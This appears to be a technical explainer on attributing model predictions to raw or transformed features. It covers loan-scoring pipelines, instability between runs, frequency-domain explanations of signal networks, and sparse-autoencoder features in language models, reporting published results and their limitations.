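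Chen, Lundberg and Lee computed attributions for 1,000 applicants, comparing each with 100 baseline applicants. They replaced the five variables that had the highest positive attributions and, separately, the five that had the most negative ones. The rescale rule performed about as well as the best alternatives, KernelSHAP and IME, and was several orders of magnitude faster. It was also ten times faster than LIME and much more accurate.

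These tests depend mainly on which variables a method ranks highest. In the threshold example, the rule gives debt 0.75 instead of 1 but still ranks it first, so it would pass. The results therefore support using the rule to find the most important variables, but they are weaker evidence that the amounts are right. The simulated lender is also a fairly easy case, because each variable enters only one of the three models. If the same late payment affected both scores, the rule would have to combine its effects along two paths.

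Some of the lender's 22 "original" variables aren't raw, either. One is the applicant's revolving balance divided by her credit limit. An attribution to this variable leaves her with the same question as an attribution to the debt-to-income ratio, because the rule can trace attributions back only to the first stage of the lender's software.

The rule also works for stages after the model, which can help find errors in raw data. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a model on US health surveys from 1999 to 2008 to predict deaths, and then changed people's weights in the 2011–2014 surveys from kilograms to pounds. They added the model's error as a final stage and attributed it to the inputs. Weight clearly stood out in the attributions for people who died, but not for survivors, because a higher weight made the model more confident that a person would survive. In this test, the rule was about a hundred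 times faster than the alternatives.

### Scores from other companies

A consumer score is a prediction about a person's behaviour that one company sells to others. Credit scores are the oldest example, and newer ones predict fraud or health risks. The industry is large, and a 2014 study by the US Federal Trade Commission found that one data broker had 3,000 data segments on nearly every American consumer. If a lender's model uses such a score, even a perfect explanation of that model may show only that the score was too low, and not whether the score depends on something closely related to race or another protected characteristic.

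In the simulated pipeline, the fraud and credit scores were among the bank's most important inputs. When the researchers passed the attributions back to the raw inputs, the age of the applicant's oldest account mattered most for the fraud score, and the time since her last late payment was important for the credit score. Oddly, a low number of months since the last late payment counted in an applicant's favour. This may be because the data set uses negative codes for people with no late payments on record. An attribution to a raw variable can still mislead a reader who doesn't know how the data were coded.

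Separate companies can do this calculation without sharing their models. Suppose the bank compares an applicant with one baseline person and attributes 8 points of extra risk to her credit score, which is 640 instead of the baseline's 700. It sends the 8 points to the scoring company. The company finds that missed payments account for 45 points of the 60-point difference in credit score and a short credit history for the other 15. It returns 8 × 45/60 = 6 points of risk for missed payments and 2 for credit history, and the bank adds these to its own explanation.

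The companies have to cooperate and use the same baseline people. They also have to repeat the exchange for each of those people, because the rule divides by a different score difference each time. Each reply contains a little information about the scoring model, so a company that answered enough requests would reveal how its score works.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee rule out whole-pipeline methods in this setting because they need access to every model. Strictly, these methods need only the models' outputs. The company that sells the credit score could score records that mix the applicant's values with a baseline person's. With nine variables, that means 512 scores for each baseline person, or 51,200 for 100 of them. The bank could then calculate exact attributions, but it would also learn far more about the scoring model.

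The rescale rule is fast and preserves privacy, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't always satisfy the axioms that justify Shapley values. One axiom is implementation invariance, which means that two programs with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions. In the threshold example, merging the ratio and the threshold into one step wouldn't change any decision, but it would change the attributions from 0.75 and 0.25 to 1 and 0. Under another axiom, an input that never changes the output should get no credit. Income never changes the output in that example, but the rule gives it 0.25.

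Chen, Lundberg and Lee therefore recommend the rule mainly for debugging and for finding scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest using an inherently interpretable model or running an axiom-satisfying method to completion, though they add that neither may be feasible when the models belong to different companies. Lending is high-stakes and often divided among companies, so by their own advice the rule is a fallback for lending, the setting where they promote it most strongly.

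### Cost and variation between runs

Computing exact whole-pipeline values for one baseline takes 4 runs of the pipeline with two variables, debt and income, but more than 4 million with the simulated lender's 22 variables. KernelSHAP reduces the number of runs by sampling combinations of variables, and most users also limit the number of baseline cases.

Computing the attributions still took Hwang, Lee and colleagues roughly ten seconds per borrower on one of their data sets, Give Me Some Credit. It has ten variables on 45,000 borrowers and records who fell seriously behind on payments within two years. For each explanation, the researchers ran the pipeline about 100,000 times, using all 1,024 combinations of variables and 100 baseline borrowers. Explaining 9,000 borrowers took around 24 hours on one graphics processor. A lender could easily do this for applicants who ask for an explanation,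 but doing it for every decision would take a lot of computing time.

The study is mainly about explanation multiplicity, in which repeated runs can produce different explanations of the same prediction, each valid by the method's own rules. The researchers explained each person's prediction five times, using a different random sample of 100 baseline cases each time, and compared every pair of runs. Runs disagreed most for FT-Transformer, a type of neural network for tables. Two runs disagreed about the three most important variables in 49 per cent of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, 30 per cent on a diabetes data set, 28 per cent on German Credit and 24 per cent on ACS Income.

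The top-ranked variable differed in 4 per cent of comparisons on German Credit and 6 per cent on the diabetes data, the two smaller data sets, but in 43 per cent on Give Me Some Credit. For about two thirds of the Give Me Some Credit borrowers, the five runs didn't all rank the same variable first. A lender that reported the top reason from one run could easily have reported a different reason from another run.

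The attributions moved much less than the rankings, because many variables had nearly equal attributions and small errors were enough to change their order. The disagreement comes from sampling, not from the idea of explaining the whole pipeline. On the diabetes data, which have only eight variables, it almost disappeared when the researchers used all 313 training cases as the baseline. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number of baseline cases from 100 to 1,600 cut the disagreement about the top three variables from 49 to 19 per cent. German Credit's 16 variables have 65,536 combinations, of which KernelSHAP sampled about 1,000. On that dataset, the top three still differed in roughly 9 to 13 per cent of comparisons for neural networks, even with every training case as the baseline.

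Some ways of reducing the variation between runs also change the explanations. K-means clustering replaces the training data with a small set of typical cases, and the explanations then hardly vary. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89 per cent of these explanations had a different top three features from an explanation based on all the training data, compared with 6 per cent for random samples. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right. With a fixed baseline, the rescale rule can also give the same numbers every time, and so repeat the same errors.

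Hwang, Lee and colleagues recommend running the explanation several times and reporting the range. For the German Credit applicant whose two runs had no top-three features in common, credit amount ranked from first to sixth over five runs, and the number of existing credits from second to eleventh. No variable ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs, although the model put the probability of bad credit risk at 94 per cent. This applicant was unusual, since the median applicant in the data had three variables that ranked in the top three in at least four runs. But a lender would not have known from a single run whether an applicant's rankings were this unstable.

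### Raw values that don't belong together

Varying the raw inputs prevents some impossible combinations of feature values. If a model receives debt, income and their ratio, filling in absent features separately can produce a debt of 20 and an income of 50 with a ratio of 0.5. Varying only debt and income avoids this because the pipeline recalculates the ratio from them as 0.4.

The mixed raw values can still form an impossible combination. The simulated lender's data include the ages of a person's oldest and newest accounts. Taking one age from the applicant and the other from a baseline person can make the oldest account younger than the newest. Neither T nor g was built for such a person, but the output still affects the attributions.

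Ratios can make this much worse. Suppose an applicant has a debt of 40 and an income of 100, in hundreds of dollars, and the baseline is a student with a debt of 1 and an income of 2. Their debt-to-income ratios, 0.4 and 0.5, are both ordinary. If the score is 100 times the ratio, the applicant scores 10 points lower than the student. But the Shapley calculation also combines the applicant's debt with the student's income, which gives a ratio of 20 and a score of 2,000. The resulting Shapley values are +994.5 for debt and −1,004.5 for income. They correctly add up to −10, but they would be of little use to a loan officer.

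Choosing baseline people who are more similar to the person being explained reduces the problem. Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest grouping people by characteristics they can't change, such as age and sex, and comparing each person with others in the same group. When they compared a 74-year-old man with other older men instead of the general population, sex got no credit for his predicted risk of death, age got less and physical activity got more. But this changes what the attributions measure. If a lender compared each applicant only with people on similar incomes, income would get little credit even if it had a large effect on the model's predictions.

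Conditional filling avoids impossible combinations in principle, but it can credit variables that the pipeline doesn't use. The lender can also treat debt and income as one player, which gives the pair −10 points in the student example. That number is reliable, but it doesn't separate debt's contribution from income's.

### Features computed from other people's records

Some features depend on more than the applicant's own record. Target encoding replaces a category with the average outcome among training cases in that category. If 12 per cent of past borrowers who drove lorries defaulted, every lorry driver gets the value 0.12. Driverless AI can do this for combinations of columns. The feature 32_NumToCatTE:BILL_AMT1:EDUCATION:MARRIAGE:SEX.0 in its guide holds an average outcome for people grouped by bill amount, education, marital status and sex.

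After training, the averages form a fixed lookup table, so the whole pipeline can be explained in the usual way. Changing the applicant's education means looking up the average for a different group. If nobody in the training data belonged to that group, the software has to use a substitute such as the overall average, so unusual combinations can affect the attributions here too. Equal splitting is especially risky for such a feature because it gives sex a quarter of the credit whether men and women have identical default rates or sex explains the entire difference between the groups.

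Driverless AI calculates each training case's average from other parts of the data to keep a person's own outcome from leaking into her features. With these out-of-fold estimates, two people with identical records can have different feature values during training, so z is no longer a function of x alone. An analyst who uses training cases as baselines should run the raw records of those cases through the final lookup table instead of reusing the stored training features.

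Even a correct explanation of the final pipeline does not show how updating the pipeline changes an applicant's result. Suppose five past borrowers belonged to the applicant's group and one defaulted, so her feature value is 20 per cent. If a sixth borrower in the group then defaults and the lender updates the table, her value rises to 33 per cent. Her own record has not changed, so attributions to her debt, income or education cannot explain the increase. To explain it, the lender has to run her record through both versions of the pipeline and report the difference as an effect of the update.

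Other features, such as the rank of an applicant's income among everyone who applied that week, change from day to day. The lender can explain the decision later only if it has kept the other applicants' incomes and holds them fixed while varying hers. If the rank is wrong, the error may be in another applicant's record, which she cannot check.

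## When frequencies explain a signal better than its samples

A loan applicant can use an explanation in terms of debt and income because she recognises both. But engineers who monitor machines learn almost nothing from a single raw vibration sample, which is one of thousands of values that a sensor records each second. They can learn a lot from the vibration's frequencies. If the outer ring of a ball bearing is cracked, the balls strike the crack at a rate that engineers can calculate from the bearing's dimensions and speed, so a strong vibration at that rate suggests damage to that ring.

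Many neural networks nevertheless take the samples directly as input. The analyst then has to work in the opposite direction from the lender, starting with a model of raw data and expressing its explanation in transformed features.

### Inserting a transformation and its inverse

Let f be a model that reads a recording x, and let T be an invertible transformation with z = T(x). The usual choice is the Fourier transform, which describes a recording as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, an amplitude and a phase, which is the point in its cycle at which it starts. Transforming a recording and then transforming it back changes nothing, so

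f(x) = f(T⁻¹(T(x))) = h(z), where h(z) = f(T⁻¹(z))

The analyst places the inverse transform T⁻¹ in front of the model and applies an ordinary attribution method to the combined function h. The model needs no retraining, and its outputs stay the same.

Attributions change when a signal is described by its frequencies instead of its samples. Take a signal with two samples, x₁ and x₂, and describe it by its sum, x₁ + x₂, and its difference, x₁ − x₂. For two samples, this is the Fourier transform, apart from a scaling factor. Suppose the model outputs (x₁ − x₂)², which measures how strongly the signal alternates. The table gives Shapley values with a silent signal, (0, 0), as the baseline.

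| Signal | Output | First sample | Second sample | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| (12, 10) | 4 | 24 | −20 | 0 | 4 |

The attributions sum to 4 in both descriptions. But raising both samples by 9, which doesn't change the model's output, moves the samples' attributions from 6 and −2 to 24 and −20. A sample's attribution measures the effect of setting that sample to zero, which creates a large artificial alternation when the other sample is 10 or 12. Attributing to the difference instead measures the effect of removing the alternation.

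Frequencies explain a model's output better than samples only when the model responds to something that is compact in frequency. If the output is instead x₁, the samples explain it better. For the signal (3, 1), the samples get attributions of 3 and 0, which correctly show that the model uses only the first sample, while the sum gets 2 and the difference gets 1.

### Fault frequencies in bearings

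Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, applied this idea to networks that detect cracks in the outer ring of a bearing. Each network took a quarter of a second of vibration, or 16,000 samples, as input. Attributions to those samples showed no pattern that an engineer could interpret.

Engineers usually look for such faults in the envelope spectrum. Each impact makes the machine ring briefly, and the envelope is the outline of the vibration's strength over time, without the rapid oscillation inside it. A Fourier transform of the envelope shows how often the impacts occur. The envelope alone isn't enough to rebuild the recording, so Decker and colleagues add a residual r, which holds the missing information. They require only that converting x to the pair (z, r) and back returns x. For the envelope spectrum, the conversion is

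z = F(|x + iH(x)|), r = arg(x + iH(x)), x = F⁻¹(z) · cos(r)

where F is the Fourier transform and H is the Hilbert transform, which shifts every wave by a quarter of a cycle. The residual is the phase of the rapid oscillation. The analyst fixes r at the recording's own value and attributes the output of

f̃(z; r) = f(F⁻¹(z) · cos(r))

to the frequencies in z.

Decker and colleagues trained three types of network on healthy bearings and bearings with artificial damage, then measured the share of attribution that fell on the expected impact rate and its first ten harmonics, or whole-number multiples. Among faults that engineers could also see in the envelope spectrum, this share was highest for a convolutional network, followed by an LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step, and then a fully connected network. The networks ranked in the same order on bearings with real damage, where they found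 96, 81 and 64 per cent of the faults respectively. For one real fault, the convolutional network's attributions peaked at the expected rate, while the fully connected network missed the fault and relied on unrelated peaks.

At a lower rotation speed, the fully connected network did no better than guessing. The other two rarely raised false alarms, but they missed more than 40 per cent of the faults.

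This is encouraging for engineers who must choose a network before they have much data on real faults. With only three networks, however, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The share of attribution also measures how closely a network resembles an engineer, not whether the attributions are right. For faults that engineers could not see in the envelope spectrum, the share was low for every network. The networks must have used something else, which the method did not identify.

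Holding the residual r fixed can also hide part of what a network does. If the baseline is an envelope of zero, the rebuilt signal is silent whatever its phase, so the attributions to the envelope's frequencies add up to the whole difference between the output for the recording and the output for silence. If a network recognised faults by the pitch at which the machine rings, which is part of r, the envelope's frequencies would still get all the credit, and the total would not reveal the mistake.

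The conversion is also guaranteed to work only for real pairs of z and r. LIME and similar methods remove some frequencies and keep others, which can make the rebuilt envelope negative. No real envelope is negative, so the network then receives a signal whose true envelope differs from the one under study.

### Transformation importance

Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, had earlier proposed a general version called TRIM. It adds a mask M, a list of zeros and ones that selects the transformed features to score:

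TRIM(s) = attr(h; s), where s = M ⊙ T(x)

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and attr is any attribution method. For the signal (3, 1), if the mask keeps only the difference, transforming back gives (1, −1), the alternating part. With a Fourier transform, the mask can keep a whole band of frequencies, so a scientist can score the band as one feature.

Singh and colleagues mainly used contextual decomposition, which splits each network layer's output into a part due to the selected features and a part due to everything else. They tested it on 500 simulated data sets in which a single frequency determined the class. Contextual decomposition failed to rank that frequency first in 0.4 per cent of cases, compared with 3.6 per cent for DeepLIFT and about 4 per cent for SHAP. These error rates are all low, but this is about the simplest possible frequency task.

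TRIM's main application was to a network that estimates the density of matter in the universe from maps of how mass is distributed. The network was trained on 100,000 simulated maps and had an R² of 0.92 on new ones. But it might have learned quirks of the simulation, which loses detail at small scales. TRIM assigned the most importance to features roughly the size of galaxy clusters, which are known to be sensitive to the density of matter, and less to finer detail. This fits the physics, although nobody knows independently of TRIM which scales the network used.

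They also explained a fake-news classifier by topic instead of by word. A topic model summarises a document with a few numbers, which aren't enough to rebuild the exact word counts. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, explain that without the lost information, a gradient-based method would compute the network's gradients at the rebuilt document, which may be unlike anything in the training data. The remedy is to add the residual x − T⁻¹(T(x)) back in and hold it fixed. Explanations based on learned dictionaries of features need the same step.

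### Inspection layers, masks and integrated gradients

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, call the inserted transformation a virtual inspection layer. They combine it with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back through its layers while keeping the total constant. Let Rₙ be the credit of sample n, and let xₙₖ be the part of that sample due to frequency k. The frequency's credit is then

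Σₙ Rₙ · xₙₖ / xₙ

This is the rescale rule from the loan pipeline with silence as the baseline, so it misses the effects of waves that cancel at a sample and leave xₙ at zero. Exact zeros are rare in real recordings, but Vielhaben and colleagues padded their speech recordings with zeros.

In a test of the method on artificial signals, a network had to detect up to four particular frequencies. The right frequencies received 94 per cent of the positive credit, or 80 per cent for a network trained on noisier signals. In the time domain, the credit was spread almost evenly over the whole signal.

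*FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) scores frequencies without using the network's internals. It removes a random half of the frequencies, transforms the signal back and runs the model, repeating this thousands of times. A frequency scores highly if the model's output for the correct class tends to be high when that frequency is present. On a similar artificial task, this method ranked all the right frequencies at the top, even for a network trained on noisy signals. LRP's accuracy fell from 99 to 64 per cent on the noisy version.

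Random masking gives every frequency some score, so the raw explanations are cluttered. Brüsch and colleagues therefore kept only the top 0.3 per cent of scores. That leaves about four of the 1,281 frequencies, which is also the largest number of correct frequencies in the task. An analyst who didn't know how many frequencies to expect could not choose the threshold so well.

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Fourier coefficients are complex numbers, which the original method does not cover. In the extended version, feature i gets

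2 ∫₀¹ Re[ ∂h/∂zᵢ · (zᵢ − bᵢ) ] dt

where b is the transformed baseline and Re takes the real part. These attributions add up to f(x) minus the output for the baseline. For the Fourier transform, Kechris and colleagues show that the method is equivalent to ordinary integrated gradients with a virtual inspection layer. But it also works for other invertible, differentiable transformations, including nonlinear ones.

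The paper proves that for a simple network and a signal made of one wave, the credit assigned to the wave's frequency equals the wave's amplitude times the network's response to that frequency, divided by π. This is weaker support than it seems, because when only one frequency is present, every method that gives absent frequencies no credit and preserves the total must give the same answer.

Their test on a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor is more informative. Deleting the top 3 per cent of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 9 for random frequencies and 10 for the top 3 per cent of samples. But the comparison with samples is uneven, because deleting even one frequency alters the whole recording, while deleting samples leaves the rest intact. Vielhaben and colleagues also warn against comparing these scores across domains,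 since each kind of deletion creates its own artefacts. In their test on spoken digits, deleting the features that LRP ranked highest did equal damage whether those features were samples or frequencies, so the advantage of frequencies there was that they were easier to read.

The heart-rate explanations can also show when an estimate may be wrong. In one recording, where the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, the explanation attributed it mainly to the heart rate and twice that rate. In another, where the estimate was off by 27, the explanation attributed it to interference, such as the wearer's movement.

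The best transformation depends on the task. For a network that detects epileptic seizures, Kechris and colleagues separated the brain recording into statistically independent sources. Deleting the top source changed the estimated probability of a seizure by 0.18, compared with 0.01 for a random source. For a forecasting model, they split the data into trend and seasonality, and found that the model's long-range errors came mostly from underestimating the trend. *FreqLens* (2026) also concerns forecasting, where attributions to single time steps can't directly identify periodic patterns.

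*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) bases its explanations on wavelets, short waves that each cover a limited stretch of time and range of frequencies. In images, wavelets correspond to edges and textures of different sizes at particular places. The paper scores explanations by adding the features they rank as most important to an empty input, which should raise the model's confidence quickly, and by deleting them from the original, which should lower it quickly. For photographs, the wavelet method was clearly the best on both scores. For sounds, it was the best at adding but among the worst at deleting, scoring about 0.25 compared with 0.05 for ordinary integrated gradients (lower is better). For medical volumes, it was the best at deleting, but a simple map of the model's gradients beat it at adding.

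*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) looks for patterns that a network uses across a whole data set. It groups similar activations inside the network into "concepts", then uses an inserted Fourier transform to find the frequencies behind each one. On artificial data, the concepts matched the frequencies that defined the classes, while the time-domain version showed no readable pattern.

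On real bearing recordings, one concept had a sharp peak near 2,000 Hz and others had weaker ones around 800 to 1,000 Hz. Holzapfel and colleagues relate these peaks to characteristic fault frequencies. But they used an ordinary spectrum, where a fault often appears mainly at the frequency at which the machine rings after each impact. The rate of the impacts is easier to see in the envelope spectrum. The 2,000 Hz peak may therefore show that the network responds to the ringing, but not that it has identified the damaged part.

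### When time and frequency explanations disagree

When silence is the baseline, time and frequency explanations that preserve totals must add up to the same number, so a mismatch means the calculation contains an error or an approximation. But they can divide that number in completely different ways, as Vielhaben and colleagues found with a network that sorts heartbeats into five classes.

For one normal heartbeat, the time explanation highlighted the QRS complex, the sharp spike that cardiologists also examine. The frequency explanation assigned much of the importance to frequency zero, which represents the signal's average. Across the test set, frequency zero was the most important frequency for 44 per cent of heartbeats.

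The two explanations can both be correct. Suppose a model only averaged N samples. In the sample explanation, sample n would get a credit of xₙ/N, so the largest credits would go to the spike, where the values are largest. In the frequency explanation, all the credit would go to the average. A cardiologist who saw only the sample explanation would probably conclude, mistakenly, that the model had learned to recognise the shape of the spike.

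Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network relies on a shortcut instead of the features cardiologists use. That may be too harsh, because they padded each heartbeat to 1.5 seconds, so the average may partly reflect the heartbeat's original length, which is medically relevant. A more direct test of how much the network depends on the average would be to subtract it from each recording and check whether the predicted class changes.

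In another experiment, low-pitched noise was deliberately added to every recording of a spoken "zero" to create a shortcut. The trained network then classified 98 per cent of recordings with the noise as zero, whatever the digit. The time explanation hinted at this by highlighting the moments before and after the word. The frequency explanation showed the cause clearly by assigning the credit to frequencies below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

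### Phase, overlapping windows and spectrograms

A frequency explanation usually gives one number per frequency, which combines the effects of amplitude and phase. A click and a steady hiss can have the same amplitude at every frequency and differ only in their phases. If a network detects clicks, a frequency explanation may assign importance to frequencies across the whole spectrum without showing when the click occurred.

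Analysts who need information about both time and frequency cut the recording into short windows and transform each one. Shorter windows make nearby frequencies harder to tell apart. In the artificial task of Vielhaben and colleagues, using windows a tenth as long as the recording reduced the share of credit assigned to the right frequencies from 94 to 36 per cent.

The windows usually overlap, so the representation contains the same samples more than once. Brüsch and colleagues used windows of 455 samples that overlapped by 420, so a typical sample appeared in 13 of them. This repetition gives the representation more than one inverse. Suppose T copies a single sample, so that z = (x, x). An analyst can recover x by averaging the copies or by reading only the first. Both inverses leave the model's output unchanged, but averaging splits the credit equally between the copies, while reading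 only the first gives that copy all of it.

Windows that don't overlap avoid this, and Vielhaben and colleagues can guarantee that each window's credit matches that of its samples only for such windows. But their abrupt edges create frequencies that were not in the recording. Brüsch and colleagues had to use non-overlapping windows for LRP and integrated gradients, but used smooth, overlapping ones for their own method. Their method's better deletion score for spoken digits, 0.076 against 0.127 for integrated gradients, may therefore be partly due to the difference in windows.

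An ordinary spectrogram has no exact inverse, because it records the amplitudes and discards the phases. In the two-sample example, this means keeping the sizes of the sum and the difference but not their signs. The signals (3, 1) and (1, 3) then both become 4 and 2. A model that outputs the first sample gives 3 for one signal and 1 for the other, so no function of the spectrogram can reproduce its output. The analyst has to keep the phases as a residual, as Decker and colleagues do. Kechris and colleagues exclude transformations without an inverse from their guarantees.

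### Models that receive only a spectrum

An explanation of a model trained on the amplitudes is already in terms of frequencies, and phase can't be a hidden influence because the model never receives it. But that explanation need not apply to a different model that reads the raw recording.

Vielhaben and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to recognise a speaker's sex. The one given the raw recording was right 92 per cent of the time, and the one given only amplitudes 98 per cent. When they explained both in terms of frequencies, the correlation between the explanations was only 0.43. The first network used the voice's fundamental frequency (its basic pitch) and some of its harmonics. The second used mostly the fundamental, but for women it also used noise at 18 to 20 Hz.

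Different raw recordings can have the same set of amplitudes, just as different debts and incomes can give the same debt-to-income ratio. An explanation of the amplitude network in terms of amplitudes therefore can't identify which moment in a recording mattered.

Singh, Ha and Yu used an explanation of one model to build a simpler one. They started with an LSTM that uses the changing brightness of a fluorescent protein to predict whether a cell will succeed in taking in material from outside. They then designed a wavelet so that TRIM would attribute the LSTM's predictions to as few coefficients as possible, and trained a linear model on the six largest coefficients at each of five scales.

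The linear model's R² was about 10 per cent higher than the LSTM's 0.237, and it ran more than 200 times faster. Designing the wavelet without TRIM lowered the R² to 0.231, so the explanations had contributed something that the data alone had not. The wavelet's shape matched a slow build-up of the protein followed by a sharp drop. But the linear model receives only the sizes of the largest wavelet coefficients, without their positions, so a biologist can't tell from its weights when the drop occurred.

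## Features learned by neural networks

Features such as a debt-to-income ratio or the strength of a signal at 50 Hz have known definitions. When a neural network learns its own features, T is still a fixed calculation that anyone with the network can run, but nobody decided what each feature should stand for. An analyst has to infer that from data, and a wrong inference makes the explanation wrong even if every attribution is correct.

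### Swapping features between images

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers called latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds the input from them. Some training methods encourage each latent variable to control one recognisable property, such as an object's size.

To explain image classifiers in terms of such properties, de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, introduced semantic Shapley values, in which the players are latent variables instead of pixels. For a set S of latent variables, the software encodes the image x and a randomly chosen image x′. It takes the values in S from x and the rest from x′, decodes the mixture into a new image and runs the classifier on it. Averaging over many choices of x′ gives

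v(S) = E[ f( dec( z_S(x), z_rest(x′) ) ) ]

where dec is the decoder. The ordinary Shapley formula does the rest.

The method assumes that the decoder approximately reverses the encoder. When all the latent values come from x, the classifier receives the rebuilt image, so the attributions explain its output for that image rather than the original. If the decoder blurs away a detail that the classifier relies on, no latent variable receives attribution for it. Running the classifier on both images shows how much the reconstruction changes its output. The decoder must also produce sensible images from mixtures of latent values that may not have appeared in training, and each latent variable must control one property without affecting the others.

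De Mijolla and colleagues tested the method on dSprites, a set of artificial images of white shapes. They wrote a rule that sorts the images into six classes by the number of white pixels in the top half, so they knew the right explanation in advance. Across the data, the semantic Shapley values correctly attributed most of the prediction to the shape's vertical position and size, and very little to its outline, orientation or horizontal position. For a large shape with no pixels in the top half, they correctly attributed most of the prediction to vertical position and showed that size counted against it.

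However, the researchers already knew the true properties, which helped them rotate the latent variables so that two lined up with the horizontal and vertical axes. If a latent variable had mixed the two directions, its credit could not have been assigned to either one alone. For real photographs, nobody has a list of true properties to line the variables up with. Even on handwritten digits, the autoencoder mixed the thickness of a stroke with the size of the hole it encloses, which slightly distorted the explanation of a rule for detecting holes.

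### A dictionary for a language model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents each token by a long list of numbers called an activation. Single numbers in the list seldom have a clear meaning, because the same one can be large in unrelated contexts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

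h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + e

Here h is the activation, b is a fixed offset, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and zⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. The residual e is the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't capture. Training makes e small while keeping most of the z's at zero. A dictionary might contain 16,384 features, with 64 active for any one token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, so analysts don't always have to train their own.

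If an analyst reports that a "legal citation" feature caused a model's prediction, the explanation must connect the feature to both the activation and the text. The formula connects it to the activation h, since the feature adds zⱼdⱼ to h and the residual e is the part of h that the dictionary misses. The label "legal citation" connects the feature to the text, and a person or another model inferred that label from passages where the feature was active. Labels can be accurate or wrong whether the residual is small or large.

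Even a residual of zero would not show that the dictionary contains the right features. Suppose every activation has the form (a, 0, 0), where a > 0. The single feature (1, 0, 0) reproduces them all. So do the two features (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (0.1, −0.995, 0), each with a weight of 5a, because their second coordinates cancel. The pair (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (0.1, 0, −0.995) works equally well, though its features are almost perpendicular to those of the first pair. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a general proof for activations that lie along one line and for TopK SAEs, a common type that limits the number of active features but has no penalty for reaching that limit.

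### Running the model on reconstructions

To find out how much the residual matters, researchers replace h with its reconstruction, which leaves out e, and let the model continue from there. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) defines a common measure of the result, called loss recovered:

(L_zero − L_reconstructed) / (L_zero − L_original)

L is the model's average loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. L_zero is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. This usually makes the model's predictions much worse, so the percentage of loss recovered can be high even when the reconstructions noticeably harm the model's performance. If the loss were 13 with zeros, 3.5 with reconstructions and 3 originally, the SAE would recover 95 per cent of the loss. But the remaining increase of 0.5 means the probability of the correct token has typically fallen by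 about 40 per cent.

*Line of Sight* (2025) found such a gap in a model that answers questions about images. Loss recovered was close to published results for text-only models, and replacing the activations for image tokens alone barely reduced accuracy. But replacing them for all tokens reduced accuracy to near chance, and the model stopped giving coherent answers. The researchers suspect that the SAE had learned mostly from image captions, which differ from the multiple-choice questions in the test.

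Reconstructions can also preserve most of a model's performance. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026), a detector of faulty objects kept an average of 95.95 per cent of its original AUROC across 40 categories. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a faulty image above a normal one. This percentage somewhat overstates the performance preserved, since random guessing would achieve half of a perfect AUROC.

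Errors build up when researchers replace many layers at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders to replace every multilayer perceptron (MLP) in an 18-layer language model. MLPs are the blocks that process each token separately. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a block's output from the block's input, and the cross-layer version lets a feature contribute to all later layers too. After the replacement, the model kept its top choice of next token in 50 per cent of cases. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on easy text would probably be higher. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator, which still produced the right objects in the right places but lost textures and sharp edges.

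The size of the residual is a poor guide to such losses. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), the share of variance that SAEs left unexplained ranged from 0.01 to 0.18 across the layers of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. But *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error measures distance, not whether the reconstruction keeps the information that later calculations need. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports two SAEs that explained clearly different amounts of variance in an early layer but had almost the same effect on the model's loss.

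### Training the dictionary again

If a feature corresponds to something definite in the model, a second training run should find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired up the features of the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42 per cent of the features were shared. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30 per cent were. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run.

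Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. On average, a feature had a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. That is much better than Paulo and Belrose's result, but the models differed, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder's directions, which is an easier test to pass.

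The features that rarely reappeared were also less important. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstructions, taking four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are seldom active. Removing the stable features still harmed the model's predictions far more. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same directions in different runs, so the runs seem to divide up the same part of the activation in different ways. A claim about the whole group of unstable features may therefore hold even when a claim about one of them doesn't.

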